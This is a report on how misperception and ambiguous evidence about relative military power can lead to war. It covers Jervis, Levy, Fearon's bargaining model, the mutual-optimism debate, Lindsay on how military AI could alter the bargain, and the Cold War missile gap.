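# Misperception and Ambiguity in Judging Military Power in the Age of AI

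## What strategic assessment is and how it goes wrong

Strategic assessment is a government's effort to estimate what it and its rivals could do to one another, and what each is likely to try. Intelligence officers, military planners and diplomats produce the estimates, and leaders use them to decide whether to arm, threaten, concede, wait or fight. Many of the estimates are bad. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) concluded that war can happen without misperception but in practice almost never does. He partly blamed the difficulty of assessing technological and organisational capabilities. Artificial intelligence (AI) may add to that difficulty, since much of its military value lies in software, private firms and organisational skill, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

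### What leaders try to estimate

Capabilities are what a state's forces can do. They depend on ships, soldiers, factories and other things that can be counted, but also on things that cannot. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Jack Levy, 1983) distinguishes misjudged capabilities from misjudged intentions, and also covers errors about third states, such as a neutral that might join in. Levy argued that mistakes about capabilities are especially common when they involve intangibles such as morale, leadership and the doctrine by which an army means to fight.

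Intentions are harder to judge, partly because a state may have no plan to discover. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis treated a state's intentions as the actions it feels it would take in a wide range of future situations, and added that a government may not know what it would do in a given one. An analyst can therefore go wrong by assuming that a rival has a master plan when it is improvising.

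Resolve is how much loss and risk a state will accept to get its way. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who say that President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that he could not learn this from estimates of missile numbers and flight times.

Leaders also estimate which side is gaining, and their beliefs about the next ten years can influence their decisions as much as their beliefs about the forces in the field today. Jervis argues that Austria and Germany went to war in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them.

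In this report, the balance of power means states' relative ability to win a conflict with one another. Because it is relative, a government can get it wrong by misjudging its own army as easily as by misjudging the enemy's. Net assessment compares how two sides' forces would fight each other, taking into account their weaknesses and organisation. Counting equipment is only the first step. Few people in 1940 expected Germany's fast armoured offensive to defeat France, and its success depended less on how many tanks each side had than on how each side used them.

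### One estimate, from evidence to outcome

China intervened in the Korean War in the autumn of 1950, as American troops moved north towards the Yalu River, the border between Korea and China. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had said there was no danger that the Chinese would intervene to defend themselves, because they understood that the United States was no threat to them.

The evidence itself can introduce error into such an estimate. Accurate clues to another state's intentions come mixed with noise and deliberate deception, and Jervis compares interpreting them to looking at a ball with one eye shut. A golf ball close by, a baseball further away and a basketball further still all produce the same image on the retina, and without other clues the viewer cannot tell which it is. Evidence is ambiguous in this sense when several readings are reasonable and there is no agreement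 on their probabilities.

Then somebody has to interpret the evidence. Officials in Washington knew that they had no designs on China, and Jervis finds that leaders with peaceful aims tend to assume that everyone else can see those aims. It was possible to read the situation otherwise, because India's government did so at the time. (India was no better placed when its own turn came. It saw the Chinese attack of 1962 as unprovoked.)

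An estimate can lose its hedges as it is passed up to a leader, so that "probably not" becomes "no". The leader may also have reasons to want a particular answer. Jervis notes that estimates of capability are often the product of a policy when they should be its basis, because someone who has come to see a policy as necessary is likely to believe it can work, and will distort information about the other side to fit that belief.

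A leader's decision depends on what the leader stands to gain or lose as well as on the estimate, even when the estimate is sound. Jervis borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Offered a certain $10 or a 20 percent chance of $55, most people take the $10, though the gamble is worth $11 on average. When the sums are losses, most people gamble, accepting an average loss of $11 to avoid a certain loss of $10. Two leaders with the same estimate of their chances in a war could choose differently because one of them sees the present position as a loss to recover.

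The outcome does not reliably correct a mistaken estimate either. After China entered the Korean War, American leaders still mistakenly believed that it had had no reason for alarm, so they wrongly attributed its intervention to unremitting hostility.

### Shared uncertainty, disagreement and confident error

A misperception is a gap between what a decision-maker believes about a rival or their own side and what is true. Jervis includes miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions, while Levy excludes mistaken expectations about the future and studies them as a separate variable. Under either definition, misperception differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the evidence rather than of anyone's beliefs. Ambiguous evidence makes misperception likely but not certain, because a person can still guess right.

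People often use phrases like "uncertainty about the balance of power" for three different conditions. Invented numbers help distinguish them. Suppose that any war between two states, A and B, must have a winner.

In the first condition, both sides are equally unsure. A and B each put their own chance of winning at 50 percent, so their estimates agree and add up to one. This kind of uncertainty does not necessarily prevent war. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army calculated a fifty-fifty chance of winning, and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan's leaders knew the outcome was doubtful but went to war because they thought their military position was getting worse.

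In the second condition, the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. A puts its chance at 70 percent and B puts its own at 60, which adds up to 130 percent, so at least one estimate must be too high. Theorists who treat war as a failure of bargaining give this condition particular weight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed that "wars usually begin when fighting nations disagree on their relative strength". Levy thought this left out the stakes, because two overconfident states may still decide that a small quarrel isn't worth a war, or may turn to economic pressure instead.

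In the third condition, one side is confident and wrong. For example, A puts its chance of winning at 90 percent when the true figure is 40. If B correctly puts its own chance at 60 percent, the two sides also disagree. But B may share A's mistake and put its own chance at 10 percent. The two sides then agree, and nothing in their behaviour reveals the error. Agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Jervis writes, for example, that all the participants in the First World War thought beforehand that it would be short.

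### Jervis on why the errors have a pattern

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) argues that mistakes about rivals are systematic, which makes it possible to generalize about them. The book combines experimental psychology with cases from nineteenth- and twentieth-century European diplomacy, and three of its themes matter most here.

Expectations shape what people see. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman that Jervis used in his earlier article, subjects looked at playing cards, some with suit and colour reversed. They took longer to recognise the reversed cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Leaders and analysts do much the same with reports about a rival. Existing beliefs influence judgement more when the data are more ambiguous, so their influence should be strongest for the parts of military power that are hardest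 to observe.

Jervis did not think this was simply irrational, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a scientist who revised a theory at every awkward observation would get nowhere. But holding on to a theory occasionally leads to a large error. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a star had shifted, decided that this was unreasonable, put a question mark beside the observation and so failed to discover Neptune. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to what he already believed, just as Neville Chamberlain did, and was right about Hitler because he started from a better belief. This suggests that careful method alone will not ensure accurate estimates.

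Rivals also look more hostile and more united than they are. Actions that result from muddle, or from quarrels between a government's departments, look planned from outside. Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Threatening acts are dramatic and draw attention, while cooperative ones pass almost unnoticed. For example, few American leaders drew any conclusion from the Soviet Union's signing of the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, once reasoned that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms, since the worst outcome if the Soviets proved peaceful would be wasted money. His reasoning left out the possibility that the build-up itself might frighten them. Jervis's judgement is tentative. Scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, so nobody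 knows how accurately states on good terms perceive each other.

People are also slow to change their beliefs. Jervis proposed that scholars and decision-makers err more by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too readily. People settle on an interpretation after very little confirmation, and then resist information that arrives later.

### When a misperception counts as a cause of war

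Showing that mistakes caused a war is much harder than listing the ones that came before it. According to a study that Levy cites, about 30 to 35 percent of the interstate wars since 1816 ended in defeat for the state that started them. These defeats do not necessarily show that leaders misjudged the balance. Jervis points out that a state can rationally start a war it will probably lose if it finds the alternative worse. Japan's leaders in 1941 did overrate their chances, but they also regarded giving up China, which peace required, as equivalent to national ruin. In Jervis's view, they did not need to expect victory to choose war.

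For Levy, a wrong estimate of the military balance counts as a misperception only if there is evidence that leaders ignored the uncertainties or that psychological, institutional or cultural pressures distorted their judgement, or if the estimate was grossly wrong in a way that bad luck does not explain. The last condition matters because a leader who estimated a 70 percent chance of winning and lost may still have judged the odds correctly.

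The other is that the misperception made a difference, meaning that a correct belief would have led to a different decision. Levy conceded that nobody can verify what leaders would have done with correct information. He still thought some misperceptions were plainly more dangerous than others: overconfidence in one's own forces, underestimating the chance that other states will join in, and underestimating what the war will cost.

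Jervis's treatment of the two world wars shows that the effect of correcting a misperception depends on which belief is corrected. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier, while the military balance favoured them. Their misperception technically meets the test for a cause, because correcting it would have changed their decisions, but it would not have prevented the war.

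Whether correcting a mistaken belief would have prevented war in 1914 depends on the belief. Germany expected Britain to stay neutral, but it would probably have fought even if it had known that Britain would not. Knowing how strong the defence was might not have stopped the July crisis either, because German leaders' fear of decline did not rest wholly on their belief in the offensive. But if Europe's rulers had known that they faced four punishing years of war, they would presumably have made concessions instead. In that sense, Jervis concludes, misperception caused the First World War. This claim is narrower than the familiar one that Europe blundered into war because its governments misread one another's intentions.

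Levy warns that when a state strikes in the mistaken belief that an attack is coming, whatever produced the crisis may have produced both the belief and the strike. In that case, correcting the belief would have achieved less than it seems.

### The structural view of risk from AI

Levy's warning shifts attention from the individual leader to the situation, as does an influential essay on AI, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). The essay notes that analysts had mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. It adds a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. Those changes can make disaster more likely even when every system works as designed and nobody misuses one.

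Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended. The pair's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helped one state to track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

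The essay does not discuss cases where relative power is hard to judge. It comes closest in a list of questions about new technologies, which includes whether a technology leads to "greater uncertainty or misunderstanding", but it does not develop that question. The nuclear example does depend on a belief about relative strength, since the fear of vulnerability is enough to create the pressure. Still, the argument that AI raises the risk of war by making the balance of power harder to judge is an extension of the essay. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, comes closer to making this argument. Drawing on the literature that treats war as failed bargaining, Johnson holds that a military technology matters to the extent that it alters states' perceptions of the balance.

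Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing one person's behaviour would barely affect it. By that standard, Acheson's mistake was only partly structural, because the Indian reading was available and a different secretary of state might have taken it seriously. But if the evidence about a rival's AI is ambiguous in the strict sense, replacing one competent analyst with another will do little to improve the estimate.

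## How disagreement about relative power can lead to war

When two governments interpret ambiguous evidence of their relative power differently, each may expect to gain more from a war than the other will concede in a negotiation. Blainey thought that wars usually begin with such a disagreement. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he attributed it to national moods, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men.

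Blainey's account does not fully explain why rational leaders go to war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they would do better to agree on its outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to do so. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, which the other lacks, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. This problem can cause war even between states that agree exactly about the balance of power.

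### A deal that beats war

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province they could divide anywhere. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting also inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, both expressed as fractions of the prize. A can therefore expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a to war. B prefers peace whenever A's share is smaller than p + b, because B then keeps more than the 1 − p − b it expects from war. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so the losses from fighting create the room for a deal.

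In Fearon's illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, fighting seems to be worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

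The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let A believe that its chance of winning is P, while B believes that A's chance is Q. A insists on at least P − a, and B concedes at most Q + b. No deal exists when P − a is greater than Q + b, or in other words when

P − Q > a + b.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.3, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. A then insists on at least 0.6 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.4, so no division is acceptable to both. This happens because their estimates differ by 0.4, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2.

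A smaller disagreement still leaves room for a settlement. If A believed 0.6 and B believed 0.45, A's minimum would be 0.5 and B's maximum 0.55, and they could settle in between. The two states are still mutually optimistic, since A gives itself a 60 percent chance and B gives itself 55, for a total of 115 percent. But the excess over 100 percent is smaller than the savings from peace. The same reasoning answers Levy's concern that two overconfident states may not think a small quarrel worth a war. Because a and b are fractions of the prize, they are larger when the prize is small, which leaves more room for a settlement.

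Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. The first is that states agree there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. The second is that leaders are not risk-seeking, which Fearon thought was a safe assumption for nearly all leaders, with Hitler a possible exception. The third is that the prize is divisible. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian War, but governments can usually balance a deal with money or with concessions on something else. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

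Fearon considered three possible sources of beliefs as far apart as 0.7 and 0.3. Emotion might bias a government's estimates, leading it to believe its own rhetoric about the courage of its soldiers. The world is complicated, so analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions about how new weapons and tactics will work in battle. Or one government may know something that the other doesn't. Only this last source, private information, counts as strictly rational, because Fearon used the economist John Harsanyi's definition, under which two rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs. But he suggested that complexity might turn out to cause more disagreement about relative power than private information does. That seems quite plausible for AI, which has a short combat record and which experts understand in different ways.

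### When only one side knows the odds

The example above takes the two beliefs as given. Another version of the model shows how the risk of war depends on the amount of uncertainty.

Suppose B knows p, perhaps because it alone knows how well its new targeting software works. A knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere within s of some average, m. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share x of the prize. B accepts if x is no more than p + b, and otherwise fights.

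A has to decide how much to demand. Let t = x − b, the value of p at which B is just willing to accept. B fights if p is below t and accepts if p is above it. Now suppose A raises its demand slightly.

- A gains that amount in every case where B still accepts. Those cases occupy an interval of length m + s − t.
- A also tips a B whose p is almost exactly t from accepting into fighting. A would have received t + b, and now gets t − a from the war, so it loses a + b.

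Both effects are in proportion to the tiny increase, so A should keep raising its demand until m + s − t equals a + b. At that point B accepts over a stretch of length a + b at the top of the interval and fights over all the rest. The whole interval has length 2s, so the probability of war is

1 − (a + b)/(2s), when 2s > a + b.

When 2s is at most a + b, A's best demand is one that B would accept at any possible value of p, so the probability of war is zero. In the table, m is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1.

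| s | Possible values of p | A's best demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 1/2 |

When s is 0.20, A can ask for 0.4 and be certain of peace. If it asks for 0.6, half the time it gets 0.6, and otherwise it fights a war worth 0.3 to it on average. Asking for 0.6 is therefore worth 0.45 on average, which is more than 0.4, so A risks war.

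Half of the crises in this example end in war even though neither side has misperceived anything. A's estimate of p is right on average, and B's is exact. Because m does not appear in the formula, a shift in the balance of power that both sides can see changes who gets what but not the risk of war.

The numbers depend on assumptions that real crises rarely meet. A gets a single offer and cannot follow it with a better one, B has no way to prove its strength, each side knows the other's costs, neither minds risk for its own sake, and the true odds are equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. The basic trade-off between a better deal and a higher risk of war does not depend on all of these details. In Fearon's formal proof, the uncertainty is about B's costs, and both sides agree about p. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) make p uncertain,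 as here, but the informed state can only be strong or weak. The uninformed state makes a low offer, and accepts the risk of war, unless it thinks the probability that its rival is strong is above a threshold. That threshold is the gap between the strong and weak rivals' chances of winning, divided by that gap plus the two sides' combined costs. If a strong rival would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with 0.3, and the costs add up to 0.2, the threshold is two thirds. A state that was 60 percent confident its rival was strong would still make the low offer.

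Uncertainty that both sides share equally does not cause war in this model, however large s is. If neither A nor B knows p, both use its average, m. B will concede up to m + b, so A demands exactly that and B accepts. If the leaders dislike risk, they have even more room for a deal, because the gamble of war looks worse to both.

If AI left two governments equally uncertain about the outcome of a war, and they agreed on the odds, the model gives no reason to expect more wars. The danger comes from one side knowing more than the other, or from the two sides interpreting the same evidence differently. When evidence is ambiguous, they can easily disagree about it even if neither has any secrets.

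### Why talk does not settle the matter

B cannot prevent these wars by simply telling A the value of p, because A has no reason to believe it. When s is 0.20 and p is 0.3, B is strong, and A would lower its demand from 0.6 to 0.4 if it knew this. But if p were 0.7, B would also want A to lower its demand and could make the same announcement. Fearon proved more generally that if B gives up nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says (unless A chooses among demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

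Something like this happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on what German leaders believed. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had a reason to issue such a warning whether or not it meant to fight, and Berlin knew it. To keep Germany from looking like the aggressor, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain pointed questions about what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was much harder for anyone to back down.

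A government can make its statements more believable by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing an alliance, sending forces abroad, or committing itself so publicly that retreat would damage it at home. But these actions are informative only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take them. Actions that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, because a determined state fears that risk less. A government may therefore rationally risk a war it wants to avoid to show that it is willing to fight.

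Hidden strength can also lead states to disagree about their relative power, which Fearon illustrates with the Russo-Japanese War. Japan's army thought its chances in 1904 were even, but Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150 percent. Japan had better information. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in northeast Asia, and Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few foreigners had seen fight. The Japanese government repeatedly offered to compromise. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia either, but they refused to make real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because they believed that Japan would have to settle for less.

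Japan had no good way to tell Russia how strong it was. Russia would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan on which Japan's chances depended. More generally, rivals discount claims of strength because weak states bluff, and a strong state may hide its strength because proving it would sacrifice some of its advantage. Fearon conceded that nobody had properly worked out the theory for hidden capabilities, and offered this part of his argument only as plausible.

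### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* that, contrary to the popular account, mutual optimism does not lead rational states to war. They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice should decline with a 4, because Bob won't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, she can at best tie. Bob reasons the same way about a 4. Once both would decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie too. They would then play only if both had a 6, which is always a tie. A tie isn't worth the fee, so nobody plays.

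The point for international politics is that a rival's willingness to fight is itself evidence that the rival is strong. Fey and Ramsay proved that when states take this into account, war never occurs in equilibrium under certain conditions:

- both states start from the same prior beliefs, and when war is coming both know it;
- war happens only if both stand firm, so either can choose a settlement instead;
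- the terms of the settlement do not depend on which of them chose it.

The result holds even when leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome information. Fey and Ramsay chose these conditions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and did not claim that all crises meet them.

Slantchev and Tarar object that letting either side choose the settlement amounts to letting one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their example, each state has an even chance of winning and would suffer losses worth a quarter of the prize in any war, so fighting is worth 1/4 of the prize to each. The settlement gives one state 4/5 and the other 1/5. The state with 1/5 would do better to fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its rival can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that these rules prevent war regardless of what the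 two states believe about each other.

The argument about a "hot line" involves the same disagreement. Fey and Ramsay reasoned that if two countries about to fight could still telephone each other, at least one would always want to call with an acceptable offer. Slantchev and Tarar therefore analysed a version of the bargaining model in which the state that is content with the status quo can reopen talks every time its rival chooses war. There is no war in that model, but the contented state makes no concessions either. Its rival's threat to fight has no force, because the contented state can postpone the war for ever by making offers that it knows its rival will refuse.

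Fey and Ramsay also pointed out that when a state refuses an offer, the refusal reveals its strength, so the other side is no longer optimistic when war begins. This holds if a rival can only be strong or weak, but Slantchev and Tarar show that it need not hold with three possible strengths. In their numerical example, a rival might have a 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of winning. A state whose lowest offer has just failed may still think a middling rival is more likely than a strong one. If it got another turn, it would make an offer that the middling rival would accept but the strong one would refuse.

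Later papers narrowed the question but did not settle it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, consider models in which either side can start a war, including the standard bargaining model. They find that war can occur without mutual optimism, and that mutual optimism does not always lead to war. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, try several definitions of mutual optimism and call it "at best a partial explanation for war" under each of them.

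How closely war tracks mutual optimism depends on how optimism is defined. Slantchev and Tarar call the uninformed state optimistic when it is confident enough of its rival's weakness to make the low offer, and the informed state optimistic when it really is strong. By those definitions, war occurs in their model exactly when both are optimistic. If mutual optimism means instead that the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, war and mutual optimism no longer coincide exactly. In the earlier example, if s is widened to 0.30, A's best demand becomes 0.7. If p is actually 0.55, B knows that its own chance of winning is 45 percent. A puts its own chance at 50 percent, so the two estimates add up to only 95 percent. But B would have conceded no more than 0.65, so it refuses A's demand and they fight.

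Private information about military strength can still lead to war, which is the claim that matters most for AI, and Fey and Ramsay say explicitly that they do not deny it. Their theorem assumes that the two governments start from the same prior beliefs, so optimism should be most dangerous when those beliefs differ. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that war may become possible again if they differ for reasons other than what each government has learned. Governments have centuries of experience with infantry and artillery to bring their prior beliefs together, but very little with autonomous weapons or AI-assisted command.

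### Uncertainty that states create, and uncertainty that deters

The explanations so far take uncertainty as given. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori treat it as something that states produce themselves, by choosing their military capacity in secret. If state A expected state B to arm and made concessions to match, B could secretly save the money and still collect the concessions. But if A expected B to save the money and offered little, B might do better to arm in secret and fight. Neither prediction is reliable, so the two states keep each other guessing and accept some risk of war. If Meirowitz and Sartori are right, better intelligence alone won't end the uncertainty caused by secrecy about AI, because governments have reasons to keep recreating it.

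Uncertainty can also keep the peace. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2008) study a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. They find that ambiguity can substitute for the weapons, because a small power that leaves its rival unsure gets some of the protection of an arsenal and so has less reason to build one. The larger power is worse off, because it has to act without knowing whether the small power has the weapons.

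Suppose an attacker would gain 0.2 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 0.6 by attacking an armed one. It should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the state is armed, so even a state with no weapons can be safe. In the earlier example, A's uncertainty led it to gamble because a wrong guess meant a war with combined costs of only 0.2. Here uncertainty can deter an attack because a wrong guess would be disastrous. Doubts about a rival's AI could have either effect. Doubt about whether the rival's drones will find their targets probably encourages a gamble, while doubt about whether its AI could help it disable a nuclear arsenal probably discourages one.

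### What the evidence shows

These theories are hard to test statistically because the information that matters is by definition hidden from the other side when the decision is made, and often from scholars afterwards. Secret alliances offer a way round this. A government that has secretly gained an ally knows it is stronger than its rival thinks, and historians who later find the treaty know it too. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used such alliances to study the onset of conflict in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects, and that mutual optimism is a significant as well as plausible factor in conflict.

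The model with one informed side predicts this pattern, since there too fighting happens when B is stronger than A had reason to expect. But the pattern doesn't prove that the hidden strength caused the conflict. Governments may sign secret alliances because they already expect to fight. A secret promise of help from another army is also much simpler than an advantage in software, which even the state that has it may be unable to measure.

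Other research has looked at uncertainty about who would win. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Robert Schub*, a page that collects its articles on his work, scholars until recently agreed that states with equal capabilities were more inclined to fight because the outcome was so uncertain. An article there about newer research describes war onset under such uncertainty as "unlikely" in its headline. The bargaining model gives a reason to distrust the older view. Two equally matched states may both know that their chances are even, and they can then reach a deal. The risk of war in the model depends on s and on which side knows more, whereas equality describes m, the average.

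The evidence from diplomatic records is less favourable to the theory. If private information about military strength were often important, leaders in a crisis should treat a rival's firmness as a sign that it is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he did not know of a clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their beliefs about a rival's willingness to fight. One possible explanation is that secrets about capability matter less than secrets about resolve. Another is that leaders fail to draw the inference that Alice and Bob draw, so the reasoning that is supposed to reduce mutual optimism seldom begins. That would fit Jervis's finding that people cling to established views.

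### What AI could change in the bargain

The political scientist Jon Lindsay applies these questions to military AI in *The More Dismal Science*, a response paper for a 2024 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Lindsay (2024) points out that the simplest bargaining model has four parts: the power to win, the costs of war, each side's demands, and uncertainty about any of these. AI could affect all four. He doubts the common assumption that better data, chips and algorithms turn directly into military power, but he grants it for the sake of argument because the political difficulties appear even if it is true.

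If AI increases A's power to win by improving its forces, and B can see this, B should concede more and the two can still avoid war. Lindsay thinks that war would become less likely and successful coercion more likely. (In the example with uniform uncertainty, the risk of war stays the same and only the division of the prize changes.) But many plans for using AI in battle depend on speed, stealth and surprise. A state that reveals such a capability to extract concessions gives its rival the chance to prepare against it. Japan faced the same problem in 1904, and Lindsay observes that it already makes cyber weapons, which rely on hidden flaws in the target's systems, of little use for deterrence. AI that increases a state's power without its rival's knowledge makes miscalculation more likely.

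Surprise can also narrow the range of deals that would prevent war, an effect Fearon analysed. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.55 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A deal must give A more than 0.55 − a to keep A from attacking, and less than 0.45 + b to keep B from attacking. If the costs a and b are each 0.1, stable deals range only from 0.45 to 0.55, half as wide a range as there would be without the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but a narrower range leaves less room for other misjudgments.

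AI's effect on the costs of war is harder to predict. Machines that replace soldiers could lower those costs for both sides, which would shrink the bargaining range. In the uniform example with s at 0.10, halving the combined costs from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of war from zero to one half, even though uncertainty about the balance has not increased. AI could also make war more destructive, which would widen the range. Lindsay doubts that automated war will have low costs in practice, since both sides have used drones in a long war of attrition in Ukraine.

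Force that puts few soldiers at risk also makes resolve harder to judge. A government may send robots because they work best or because it cannot bear casualties, and its target can't tell which. The target may try to find out by hurting people instead of fighting machines. Consistent with this, Lindsay cites research on Pakistan in which militants who came under drone attack carried out more attacks on civilians.

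AI could also give states more to fight over, if military power depends on chips, data and skilled people. Lindsay's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, whose importance to AI may make Taiwan matter more to the United States. Because a and b are fractions of the prize, increasing its value has the same effect as reducing the losses from war. If the prize doubled in value and those losses stayed the same, a + b would fall by half.

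Lindsay expects clashes between automated forces to be chaotic and hard to predict, which he considers bad for deterrence. The bargaining model only partly supports this view. If both sides find the fighting equally hard to predict, and both know it, the uncertainty should not by itself lead them to war. That uncertainty is dangerous if one government has tested its systems and knows how they behave while its rival is guessing, or if both have tested their own systems and each draws its own conclusions about the other's.

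Lindsay finds the overall effect of AI on national security indeterminate, because AI can move the four parts in different directions and governments will differ over which to put first. In the formula, if AI doubled s from 0.10 to 0.20, the probability of war would rise from zero to one half, but if it also doubled the combined costs of fighting, to 0.4, the probability would stay at zero. AI therefore makes war more likely through this mechanism if it widens the gap between what one side knows and what the other can find out faster than it raises the costs of fighting.

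## Why military power based on AI is hard to measure

Governments and scholars had trouble measuring military power long before AI, so it is more useful to compare estimates of AI-based military power with that poor record than with perfect knowledge.

### The record before AI

Most statistical studies of conflict use a single index of power, the Composite Indicator of National Capability. Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War* that the index is built from a country's share of the world total in six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. AI affects the index only through military spending and energy consumption.

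Scholars compare two countries' scores to get the capability ratio. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes "barely better than random guessing". Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine-learning models to the same underlying data to produce a new score, which estimates the probability that one country would beat another if they fought (the p of the bargaining model). The new score predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

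So part of the fault lay in how scholars combined the data, not in the data themselves. But the old ratio was so little better than guessing that a tenfold improvement could still be modest. If the old ratio removed 1 percent of the error from guessing, a tenfold improvement would remove 10 percent. Some of the remaining error probably has little to do with strength, because the outcome of a dispute can also depend on which side cares more.

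Williams finds that measures of power correlate strongly, and doubts that choosing one over another will often change a study's results much. Carroll and Kenkel's results suggest that the choice may matter more. When they used their score in 18 earlier studies that controlled for power, it usually improved the fit. In another replication, their score reversed the original conclusion by showing that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits held most of the power. Bargaining theorists would expect roughly this result, since such a state has the most to gain by demanding a new division of benefits.

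### The missile gap

Intelligence agencies can also badly misjudge things that are easy to count once found. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites soon followed. According to a history by the CIA (1975), the "missile gap" controversy began with the estimate that American agencies drafted in response. The agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a crash basis.

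Two years later the agencies had still not positively identified a single site where the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs. They based their estimates partly on how many missiles they calculated Soviet planners would need. Their estimate for 1959, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, warns that these calculations were especially sensitive to assumptions about how well Soviet planners expected their missile to perform and how large they expected the American nuclear force to become.

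Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers therefore depended on views about Soviet aims. Most of the agencies thought Moscow wanted a substantial deterrent and some ability to strike first, and forecast 350 to 450 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and forecast 640.

After new evidence arrived in 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force that September (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). A later American estimate, also in the Office of the Historian's collection, put the number of launchers deployed for the first-generation missile at four.

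| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Majority forecast, 1959 | 140–200 |
| Air Force forecast, 1959 | 185 |
| Majority estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
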